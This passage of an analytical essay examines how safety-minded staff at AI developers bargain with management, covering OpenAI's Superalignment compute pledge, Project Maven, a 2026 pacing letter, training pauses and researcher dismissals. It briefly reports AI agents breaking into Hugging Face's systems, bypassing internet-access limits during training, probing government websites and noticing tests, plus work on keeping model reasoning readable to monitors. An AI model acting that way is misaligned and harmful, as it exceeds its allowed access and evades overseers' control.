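Ellen also argues that safety staff improve the company's reputation, which helps it recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers. He adds that 80,000 Hours strengthens this effect by listing posts such as product engineer and IT support among jobs "handpicked" for tackling the world's most pressing problems. By his account, it removed one listing after he complained but kept most of the others. The listings show that 80,000 Hours was sending people into commercial work, but not how much the companies gained from the association.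 Asking new recruits whether a company's safety team influenced their decision to join could help measure that gain. A commenter who favours joining concedes that companies will use safety staff for publicity, but argues that they would do so anyway with less able people.

His remaining objection is that managers can order safety staff to do something else. This is true of nearly every employee, so the strength of the objection depends on how often it happens. Ellen had heard third-hand that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time preparing the Gemini models for release, but he could not confirm it. A better-documented case concerns what a safety team can do when its managers do not give it what they promised.

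### The promise of 20 per cent

OpenAI's short-lived Superalignment team had advantages that Shlegeris's ten lack. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, co-led it. OpenAI also publicly pledged the team 20 per cent of its computing power, though the pledge covered only what the company had secured by July 2023, for use over four years.

The cut-off date made the promise smaller than it sounded. If the company had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and doubled its supply every year, it would have 800 units by 2026, and the promised 20 would be 2.5 per cent of the total. Shlegeris's ten people would have 3 per cent, or 24 units, which is why a third critic in the discussion of *Ten people on the inside* thought no careless company would give them so much.

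The team did not get even the smaller amount. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that the team had never received close to 20 per cent. When Jan Leike, the other leader, resigned that month, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

This failed promise weakens the hope that a large budget and a senior ally will protect a safety team. Both depended on the agreement of people who also had products to release, and the team had no way to enforce the promise when that agreement ended. One case does not prove that safety staff are powerless, though, and the circumstances were unusual because Sutskever had lost much of his standing after he joined the board's unsuccessful attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.

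## How employees use their numbers and scarcity to press management

OpenAI suffered little immediate harm when it refused the Superalignment team computing power. Employees have more influence when they can make a refusal damage the company. They do not need to persuade anyone if managers expect refusing to do more harm than agreeing.

### Voice, exit and the cost of a refusal

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman described two ways customers and members can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which hurts the organisation but makes its managers guess why, or they can object, which tells managers the reason but is easy to ignore. Hirschman argued that objecting works better when people could plausibly leave. If leaving is too easy, though, those who care most go first, and managers no longer hear their objections. A strike combines leaving and objecting,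 since strikers withdraw their work but intend to return.

Suppose a group of employees threatens to resign unless the company makes a concession. Let L be what the company would lose if they left, q the probability that they would really go, as management sees it, and K the cost of the concession. Management does better to give in when

q × L > K.

Some staff at a hypothetical developer with 3,000 employees want it to hold back a model for a month, which would cost $100 million. If 400 people in sales, support and general engineering threaten to resign, and each would cost $100,000 to replace, the company stands to lose $40 million, so it will let them go even if it is certain they mean it. With 800 people, the loss would still be only $80 million. But if the threat comes from 20 researchers who are the only people able to carry out the company's next training run, losing them would delay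 the next model by six months and cost $600 million. They make up less than 1 per cent of the staff, but the company should give in if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that they would leave.

The 20 also have to act together. If three left, the other 17 might keep the work going with a week's delay, so a lone objector has little leverage. Each may also prefer that somebody else goes first, which is Granovetter's threshold problem on a small scale. They could solve this with a pledge that binds nobody until, say, 15 have signed.

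Management is more likely to believe a threat to resign when the employees making it would lose little by leaving. An offer from a competitor makes the threat more credible, and shares they would forfeit make it less so. A sincere wish to prevent harm can also weaken the threat. Managers have little reason to fear the departure of someone who, like Neel Nanda, stays because he believes his work there reduces the risk.

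The best AI researchers are among the hardest employees to replace. In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI repeats a technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though he adds that the number has since grown. He puts the pay of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. Axios reporter Curi (2026) writes in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for staff in 2025 drove pay packages for the very best into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

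The investor also sees limits to this power. Training a model can cost billions of dollars, and executives control that money. Some people have resigned because they could not change their company's direction, and he expects others, often with similar ideas, to replace them.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google was working for the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5 per cent of Alphabet's workforce of 85,000, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would let the contract lapse the following year, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It kept the right to work with the armed forces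 in other ways, so the employees got only part of the promise they had asked for.

The concession cost Alphabet little money. Press reports valued the contract at around $9 million, less than a ten-thousandth of the company's 2017 revenue. Internal emails obtained by journalists suggested it might grow to $250 million a year, still under a quarter of 1 per cent of that revenue. With K so small, even a modest fear of losing engineers could have been enough to bring the concession about.

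A much smaller group may have had as much effect as the 4,000. Bloomberg reported that nine influential Google engineers refused that year to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically isolates computers from other networks. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military contracts, but postponed it after they refused.

Maven went ahead with other contractors, so the protest probably didn't affect what the Pentagon received, although it changed what Google built. Google removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, and two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. The staff could have defended the pledge only by making a credible threat again, but the workforce had changed and military work was now worth more to the company.

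### OpenAI in November 2023

Employees made the largest threat of resignation at a frontier developer to bring back its leaders, not to demand caution. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Allwork.Space's *Employee Power Play Puts Altman, Brockman Back at the Helm of OpenAI* (2023) reports that more than 730 employees then threatened in a letter to join a new AI research team at Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman later said that about 95 per cent of staff had signed, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed. Altman returned five days after his dismissal.

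The board faced losing nearly all of the company's employees, so L was close to its maximum. Management had strong reason to believe the threat, because Microsoft was ready to hire the signers and, as Fortune (2023) reported, some people had already gone there. The signers would also have given up unusually little by leaving, since they would have kept the same colleagues and boss.

Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft, which was offering the employees jobs, was a major investor. OpenAI had been preparing a sale of employees' shares, so many signers had money at stake. Some probably signed because nearly everyone else had and a missing name would stand out.

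The demand did not mention speed or safety, but its success weakened a possible check on the company. OpenAI had given its board the power to put the company's mission before its profits, and three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman lost their seats. Staff can evidently use their scarcity to defend a chief executive or their own income, as well as to ask for caution. If a larger share of the hardest-to-replace staff were safety-minded, that would affect how those staff used their leverage, but would not give them more of it.

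### A letter that asked little of the companies

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They made no threats. Their letter set no speed limit or deadline and required nothing of any company.

This modesty helped the letter spread. It had 1,224 signatures the day after its release, when thezvi wrote about it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He credits three choices of wording. The drafters asked only for preparations to slow down. They wrote of "pacing" development instead of using "pause" or "shutdown", as earlier campaigns had. They also did not spell out how bad the worst outcomes might be. People could therefore sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI was or whether it was time to act. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed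 while saying he did not know whether or when slowing down might be necessary.

The same wording makes the letter weak as a bargaining tool, because an employer cannot tell from a signature what the signer would refuse to do or what would make her leave. A letter that demanded a six-month halt would have drawn fewer signatures, but management would have learned more from each one.

Signatures were spread unevenly between companies. A count that thezvi quotes compares the names on the website with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

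| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Together | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

No xAI staff signed. Support was highest at Anthropic, whose management had said in June that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or pause AI work. Employees may have signed more readily where they knew their bosses agreed. If so, the company's position helped produce the high share at Anthropic, not the other way around.

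Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and OpenAI wrote that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, as Metz and Ghaffary reported. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the letter was closer to joint lobbying of Washington by staff and management than to pressure on those leaders.

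The statement may have had more effect on what the signers knew about one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Such common knowledge would make later demands easier to organise.

### The campaign against a political donation

OpenAI's employees put more direct pressure on management over money in politics. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million, and pledged another $25 million, to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

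In May 2026, staff pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, about the company's relationship with the super PAC Leading the Future. An employee described the meeting to Transformer, which reported it in *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI responded at the start of June with *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, a post stating that the company had given nothing to any super PAC and that employees who donated to one spoke only for themselves. Some researchers were pleased, and one noted that staff could now show the post to congressional aides. But the statement was OpenAI's only concession, and the second $25 million was still due.

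In July, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven employees had given more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who want tighter rules for frontier developers. The sum was less than 1 per cent of what Brockman had already given, and Leading the Future had announced more than $100 million in backing. The donations were too small to change the balance of spending, but they showed the public that researchers were paying to oppose their own president.

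At the end of September Brockman dropped the second donation. In an internal message obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, he wrote that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and kept reflecting on the company. Lovely (2026) soon published a set of the staff's internal messages on the subject in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. In some, employees warned that the affair was harming the company's reputation and could drive talent to competitors such as Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's Arabic account of the leak, *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026).

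Warning that colleagues might leave is a mild way to threaten exit. The person giving it can present it as loyal advice and does not have to resign if management ignores it. The warning was plausible because Anthropic had a reputation for being stricter on safety and hired the same kind of researcher. Safety-minded staff at Anthropic have less leverage of this kind, since moving to a less cautious competitor would make little sense as a protest over safety.

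The group kept operating after Brockman's retreat. It held on to the first $25 million and had also received a total of $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Three weeks after the retreat, it was spending on at least 48 congressional races, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

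### From policy to the pace of training

Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. An investor in OpenAI said that chief executives had to put safety first and accept regulation if they wanted to keep their best researchers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company, though a White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner. Scarcity has not protected every researcher, as OpenAI fired three employees the day before the article appeared.

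Demands about training itself grew after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) draws on interviews with a dozen employees of the leading companies. Six said that staff were urging top executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards, a push that intensified in September after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Executives had reasons to refuse, since OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, Chinese developers were close behind, and an agreement between American companies to slow down might break antitrust law. Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its competitors, but this did not settle whether it would slow down alone.

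By November some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Others thought the problems could be fixed, or wanted the companies to keep such models for internal use. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even at a cost, but that keeping a model internal did not make it safe. This is a good reason not to treat a delayed release as a pause, since a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Mills's sources, who numbered more than two dozen, are enough to establish that employees were having this argument, but not how many of the companies' roughly 16,000 employees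 wanted training to stop.

Some employees began organising to make demands together. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the coalition, described the choice facing staff much as Hirschman had. She said they might be asking whether to leave, and encouraged those who stayed to ask how to use their leverage.

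Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that employees could strike. American law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions. Demands for larger safety teams or whistleblower protection might qualify, but other safety demands might not. The essay treats this legal uncertainty as a minor problem because companies would hesitate to dismiss researchers they could barely replace. An organised workforce could also make management's promises more believable. If the Superalignment team had been able to call a strike when it didn't receive the computing power it was promised, OpenAI would have had a reason to deliver it.

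The essay also proposes that researchers at rival companies coordinate their refusals. Suppose OpenAI wants to use a model design that is harder to monitor because it fears that Anthropic will do so first. Researchers at both companies could agree to refuse the work as long as the others refused too. Neither company could then build the design, so neither would have to fear that the other would. Employees would thus change the prisoner's dilemma their employers face, and talks between workers attract less antitrust scrutiny than talks between companies. The essay concedes that such a deal might be borderline legal and that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build the design. It also urges staff to act soon, since AI that automates research would remove the scarcity on which their bargaining power depends.

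### Whether the staff caused the changes of 2026

Employees who campaigned for a change have a reason to exaggerate their influence, because they want the credit, while companies have a reason to play it down, because admitting that they gave way invites more demands. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drives the company's policy. Researchers could still influence that policy, since they are usually the first to see what the technology does. But executives can see it too, and they might have reached the same conclusions without any campaign.

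It is easiest to see the influence of staff where management first wanted the opposite and nothing else explains its change of mind:

| Change in 2026 | Had management resisted it? | What else pushed the same way |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic endorse the pacing letter | No, senior executives signed it | News of the Hugging Face attack a week earlier |
| Brockman drops his second donation | Yes, he had pledged the money | Democrats' campaign against the super PAC |
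| OpenAI backs state bills | Yes, it had resisted regulation | Public backlash, and a belief that some regulation was inevitable |
| OpenAI pauses training | Not clearly | Its own security incidents |
| Anthropic delays its next model | No, Amodei had called for a slower pace | The company's wish for stronger safeguards |

OpenAI's pauses closely followed failures of its systems. In August, Axios reported that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In September it paused training of its most capable models again. The Press Trust of India linked the second pause to an agent that had bypassed limits on its internet access during training. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

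The attack on Hugging Face alarmed researchers, who began meeting to discuss what to do, and also gave executives their own reason to pause training. Staff protests and training pauses would therefore have appeared at about the same time even if neither had affected the other. The incidents may also have influenced executives partly by alarming staff, and executives might have resumed training sooner if their researchers had been calm. Distinguishing between these explanations would require records of the meetings at which executives chose to pause, or evidence from a company that had a similar incident but a contented workforce.

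Anthropic's delay is harder to attribute to an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would postpone its next flagship model's pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he denied any safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had already moved from expanding the models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller experiments continued. The delay is good evidence of a change in direction because it came less than two weeks after the company had sold shares to the public.

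It is weaker evidence of bargaining, because Amodei already favoured slowing down and staff did not need to threaten him. They had been asking for a pause since at least September, and he had published an essay in favour of a slower pace that same month. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, though xAI's employees had been the ones missing from the pacing letter. He gave up nothing by endorsing it, but his endorsement suggests that executives can publicly support caution without a visible campaign among their own staff.

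Politics makes it harder to attribute the other two changes to employee pressure. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, claimed Brockman's retreat as a success for progressives who had tried to make the super PAC "toxic". Brockman's own message is better evidence, and in it he mentioned both the people at OpenAI and the company's image. Staff pressure probably contributed, but the message cannot show that it would have been enough alone. The evidence that employees influenced company support for the state bills is weaker. Curi reports that companies had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape it, which gave them a reason to support a bill at the last moment whatever their researchers thought.

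Anthropic made a similarly limited concession on its draft federal bill. After critics attacked the leaked text, the company promised to rewrite the part that overrode state laws. Wiblin notes that its offer would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate emergency shutdown mechanisms, but apparently not halt the training or use of a model. Anthropic gave ground on the details but kept the most important provision.

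Where staff most plausibly persuaded a company to be more cautious, the change cost the company little. Google gave up a small contract, and Brockman kept $25 million that had been due to a group with other wealthy donors. An incident or the chief executive's own views could also explain the costlier concessions, such as the pauses in training. The share of staff who took part does not predict the result well, since about 5 per cent signed at Google and a small group of researchers seems to have led the pressure at OpenAI. Employees once forced a frontier developer to reverse a major decision, the removal of its chief executive, but this took nearly all of them, with jobs waiting at Microsoft and investors on their side.

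## Hiring, departure and dismissal: why the share may stop growing

Employees can press management only while they work for the company. Google dropped its pledge on weapons after seven years of staff turnover, and few of those who had demanded the pledge may still have been there to object. Whether safety-minded employees become numerous enough to influence a company therefore depends on who joins, who leaves and whom management dismisses.

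### People who fit

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that people's attributes are "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior" (quoted in Jackson and Chung, 2008, *The People Make the Place Complicated*). His account, called attraction–selection–attrition, has three steps. People apply to organisations that seem to share their values, organisations hire the applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Each round makes the staff more alike, so a dissenting minority would tend to shrink even if nobody set out to remove it.

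In the largest test, *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues compared the personalities of about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found that managers in the same organisation resembled one another. This fits the theory, but data from a single point in time cannot show whether the resemblance came from hiring, from departures or from colleagues becoming more alike. Personality is also a poor guide to whether someone would accept a delay for the sake of safety.

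In *ASA theory*, Billsberry (2004) reviews studies of the separate steps and finds that they disagree. In 93 top management teams at American banks, the members who differed most from their colleagues in characteristics such as age and education were the most likely to leave. A study of managers in four British organisations supported the first two steps but not the third. Billsberry tested attraction by comparing the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of the companies' staff and of people looking for similar work elsewhere. The applicants resembled others in their line of work, but once he had allowed for that, they were no closer to the company they had chosen. *Do People Make the Place?*, an earlier experiment on job offers, also found only weak signs that like attracts like.

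If AI researchers behave like Billsberry's applicants, those who want to work on safety will go wherever there is a safety job, and a developer can raise or lower the share of such researchers among its recruits by changing which posts it advertises. But AI companies probably differ more in reputation than utilities do. Anthropic's employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* at three times the rate of OpenAI's, as one would expect if worried researchers preferred to work at Anthropic.

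### How turnover limits the share

A simple model shows how large a share a company can sustain. Let h be the safety-minded share of new hires, g the yearly growth in headcount, q₁ the fraction of safety-minded staff who leave each year and q₀ the fraction of other staff who do. If s is the safety-minded share now, the company must hire enough people to replace everyone who leaves and to grow by g. The share stops changing when the safety-minded hires are just enough to replace the safety-minded leavers and keep pace with the company's growth:

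h × [g + q₁s + q₀(1 − s)] = (g + q₁)s.

Solving for s gives

s = h(g + q₀) / (g + q₁(1 − h) + hq₀).

If both groups leave at the same rate, s equals h. Suppose instead that 20 per cent of hires are safety-minded, and that each year 30 per cent of safety-minded staff leave but only 10 per cent of the others do. These numbers are illustrative, because developers that will not say how many safety staff they have do not publish such rates either.

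| Yearly growth in headcount | Share at which safety-minded staff settle |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16% |
| 20% | 13% |
| None | 8% |
| Shrinking by 5% | 5% |

Growth keeps the share higher because a fast-growing company consists mostly of recent hires, who have had little time to leave. Suppose a company of 1,000 people, 200 of them safety-minded, has stopped growing. In the first year it loses 60 safety-minded employees and 80 others, and 28 of the 140 people it hires to replace them are safety-minded. It then has 168 safety-minded employees. After five years it has 104, and the number eventually settles at about 77. If the company had grown by half in the first year, its safety-minded staff would have increased from 200 to 268, but their share would have fallen below 18 per cent. A developer can therefore truthfully announce that it has more safety staff than ever even as their share of the company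 falls.

In the earlier example of the optional safety test, the test spread to everyone once more than 11.1 per cent of staff were committed to it. If all the safety-minded employees were committed, their share of staff at the company that had stopped growing would fall below that level in the fifth year. A test that everyone already ran could survive, because people would run it to match their colleagues, but one that was still spreading might stall.

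In this model, keeping safety-minded staff affects their share more than recruiting them does. If they left no faster than anyone else, their share would stay at 20 per cent. To hold it there through recruitment alone, the company without growth would need to fill 43 per cent of its vacancies with safety-minded people. Persuasion also has a large effect, because most staff are not yet safety-minded. If just 2 per cent of the other staff became safety-minded each year, the share would settle at 14 per cent instead of 8. If a tenth of the safety-minded staff stopped being safety-minded each year but stayed at the company, it would settle below 6 per cent.

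### Departures from OpenAI

The best-known evidence on how quickly safety-minded people leave comes from OpenAI in 2024. By mid-May, eight people known for their concern about safety had recently left, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. They included Sutskever and Leike, who led the Superalignment team, and two researchers the company had dismissed. Ten people, not counting administrative and communications staff, had contributed to an announcement of Superalignment grants the previous December, and only three of them remained.

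Losing seven out of ten in five months would far exceed the example's rate of 30 per cent a year. But Transformer chose that list after the departures had become news, and two of the seven had run OpenAI's non-profit initiatives and its social-impact work. The reasons also varied. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that one of the two dismissed researchers, Pavel Izmailov, had already moved from Superalignment to work on reasoning.

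That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most tasks) remained. This figure is more useful because it includes a total to compare departures against, but it is one former employee's estimate. Without a matching figure for other employees, it also cannot show that safety staff left faster than everyone else.

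OpenAI was also growing quickly. It had around 770 employees in November 2023, so 30 people were about 4 per cent of its staff. By July 2026 LinkedIn listed 10,473 employees, and keeping the same share would have taken roughly 400 people. Glass.ai found only 373 people doing safety-related work at four developers combined, probably using a broader definition. Even if Glass.ai missed many people, it is hard to believe that OpenAI's safety staff grew as fast as the rest of the company.

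OpenAI shut its Superalignment team in May 2024 and said it was integrating the group into its wider research. In October, as Miles Brundage left, it disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. If applicants choose jobs for the work, as Billsberry's did, closing these teams also reduces the safety-minded share of future hires. Spreading the remaining staff across the company exposes more colleagues to their arguments, but it also leaves people who were the majority on their old team in the minority on every new one.

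### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR while METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR is a non-profit that evaluates the risk of losing control of AI. According to the researchers' letter, as described in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang had coined the term "pacing".

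The dismissals followed a leak inquiry, described in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps people check what the models are doing. Balesni and others at OpenAI had drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people could no longer read. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. OpenAI suspected that the three had passed details of its designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings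 at two o'clock and dismissed them.

Each reports hearing a different reason. Korbak says it was how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job", as he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says it was for opening an executive's email, and that she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access to it. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

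OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that they had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator.

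Wiblin thinks the differing reasons were probably pretexts, though one inquiry could also find that three people broke three different rules. But OpenAI has since said that Wang's access to the email was not itself a problem and that using Signal, the messaging app, was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not said what else the researchers did, and outsiders cannot judge the case until it does.

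Secrecy rules could push out safety staff even if a company did not want to silence them. Safety researchers have more reason than most engineers to talk to outsiders, because auditors and rival companies' safety teams work on the same problems. Even if OpenAI applied a rule evenly, it would therefore affect more of them. The two dismissals in 2024 also followed alleged leaks. One of the researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Anthropic has since promised METR's staff access similar to an employee's, but it too withholds the design of its models.

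Losing three people out of more than 10,000 barely changes the share of safety-minded staff. The larger effect may be on those who remain. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Korbak told the Journal former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties, and that Wang fears staff will not be frank with auditors. Both are repeating or predicting what others feel, and both have a grievance, so an anonymous survey of current staff would be better evidence.

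If they are right, the dismissals raised people's thresholds. In the earlier example, 55 engineers wanted a delay but would say so only alongside 30 colleagues, and an announced poll got them to speak up. If a dismissal raised each engineer's threshold to 60, the same poll would fail even though nobody had changed their mind about the release, because each has only 59 colleagues who agree with her.

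Dismissing people can also help their cause. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the dismissals caught lawmakers' attention. OpenAI replied to the researchers' letter by publicly repeating its commitment to place outside assessors inside the company, which made the commitment harder to abandon quietly.

### The price of objecting

For many employees, the largest cost of leaving is the shares they give up, because companies usually hand shares over in stages and people who leave forfeit the rest. Someone with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years would lose $3 million by leaving after one year and $1 million by leaving after three. This keeps worried staff in the company for longer and gives them a reason to want it to grow, but it may also encourage several to leave at once when their shares vest or they can sell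 them. Curi lists favourable vesting terms among top researchers' perks, and these terms mean that the people the company most needs to keep lose less money by leaving.

An agreement not to criticise a former employer limits what a departure can achieve, though it does little to stop people leaving. It keeps the public and former colleagues from learning why they left. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign such an agreement for life, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up his shares so that he could speak. After the news site Vox exposed the terms, OpenAI released former staff from them and said it would not take back vested shares.

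Whistleblower laws make some kinds of objection less risky. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from punishing staff responsible for managing serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers. It does not obviously cover private conversations with an outside researcher such as Greenblatt, the kind of contact that OpenAI was investigating.

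### People who agree and stay

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He said he was leaving the industry, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested, as he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which limited his sacrifice. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what pressure to race would lead it to do later.

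Two senior colleagues endorsed his warning but stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that many developers' staff "desperately want to slow down", in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He said he stays because he hopes his research will make the worst outcomes less likely. Three people with similar fears made different choices, so beliefs alone do not determine who leaves.

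Loyalty is one reason. Hirschman thought it made people slower to leave and more inclined to object, which is roughly what Hubinger did when he defended his employer's efforts and criticised its readiness in the same post. Loyalty can also keep people silent if they come to see public criticism as helping a less careful rival. Coxon told Mills that sometimes excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China could help justify pushing ahead.

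People may also come to accept what once alarmed them. Billsberry cites a study published in 1961 of an American women's college with a liberal tradition, where many students from conservative families adopted liberal views to win their classmates' acceptance. Danger can become normal in a similar way. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how space shuttle engineers found damage to the rubber seals in the boosters, saw the shuttle return safely each time, and gradually reclassified the damage as an acceptable risk. The seals failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died. In a possible parallel, Coxon said that models realising they are being tested had once been science fiction but was now "just a daily fact" of the work.

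Marks says that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones, which is evidence against this. But a senior researcher who is convinced that a rival would go ahead anyway can become more afraid without becoming more willing to delay. A survey of her fears would count her as safety-minded even though she doesn't act that way at work.

### What people do after they leave

A departure that weakens safety-minded staff at one company may strengthen those at another. Anthropic is the main example. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research before he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left and founded the company in 2021, partly to put more weight on safety.

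Suppose two companies each have 1,000 employees, 100 of them safety-minded. If 80 of the first company's safety-minded employees swap places with 80 employees of the second who are not safety-minded, the safety-minded share falls to 2 per cent at the first company and rises to 18 per cent at the second, while the industry's share stays at 10 per cent. With a tipping point of 11.1 per cent, the optional safety test could now spread through the second company, though it would not have spread through either before the swap. But if Shlegeris is right that the first few safety-minded people do the most good, the first company has lost some of its most valuable staff. Whether the swap makes the technology safer then depends on whether the second company can set the pace or has to keep up with the first.

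Anthropic's record supports both views. It gave worried researchers another place to work, which made talk of defections at OpenAI more credible, and in November 2026 it delayed the pre-training of its next flagship model. But it also became another strong competitor, and Coxon wrote that its staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". If the founders had stayed, OpenAI would have kept a safety-minded leader in a powerful research post. In West Bengal, that kind of position mattered more than numbers. Yet Sutskever held an even more senior post and could not get the computing power OpenAI had promised his team.

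Other leavers have gone into oversight. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving became chief scientist of its British counterpart. Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, founded METR. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack helped to alarm Coxon, who resigned within two weeks. His post drew more than 115 million views and the attention of lawmakers. In this case, a few people influenced the public debate more from outside the companies than they could easily have done as a fraction of 1 per cent of the staff.

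However, METR could investigate only because OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry. Hindustan Times reports that Korbak had argued internally for METR to have more access. Outside investigators benefit from having an advocate like him on the staff, but OpenAI dismissed him about five weeks after METR published its report.

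## How safety practices spread between companies and states

People who change jobs take their ideas about safety with them, but a company can also adopt a rival's safety practice without hiring any of its staff. If enough developers did so, the practice could spread across the industry without putting any of them at a competitive disadvantage. Sometimes, though, companies announce the same practice as a rival but don't follow it.

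### How a norm spreads among states

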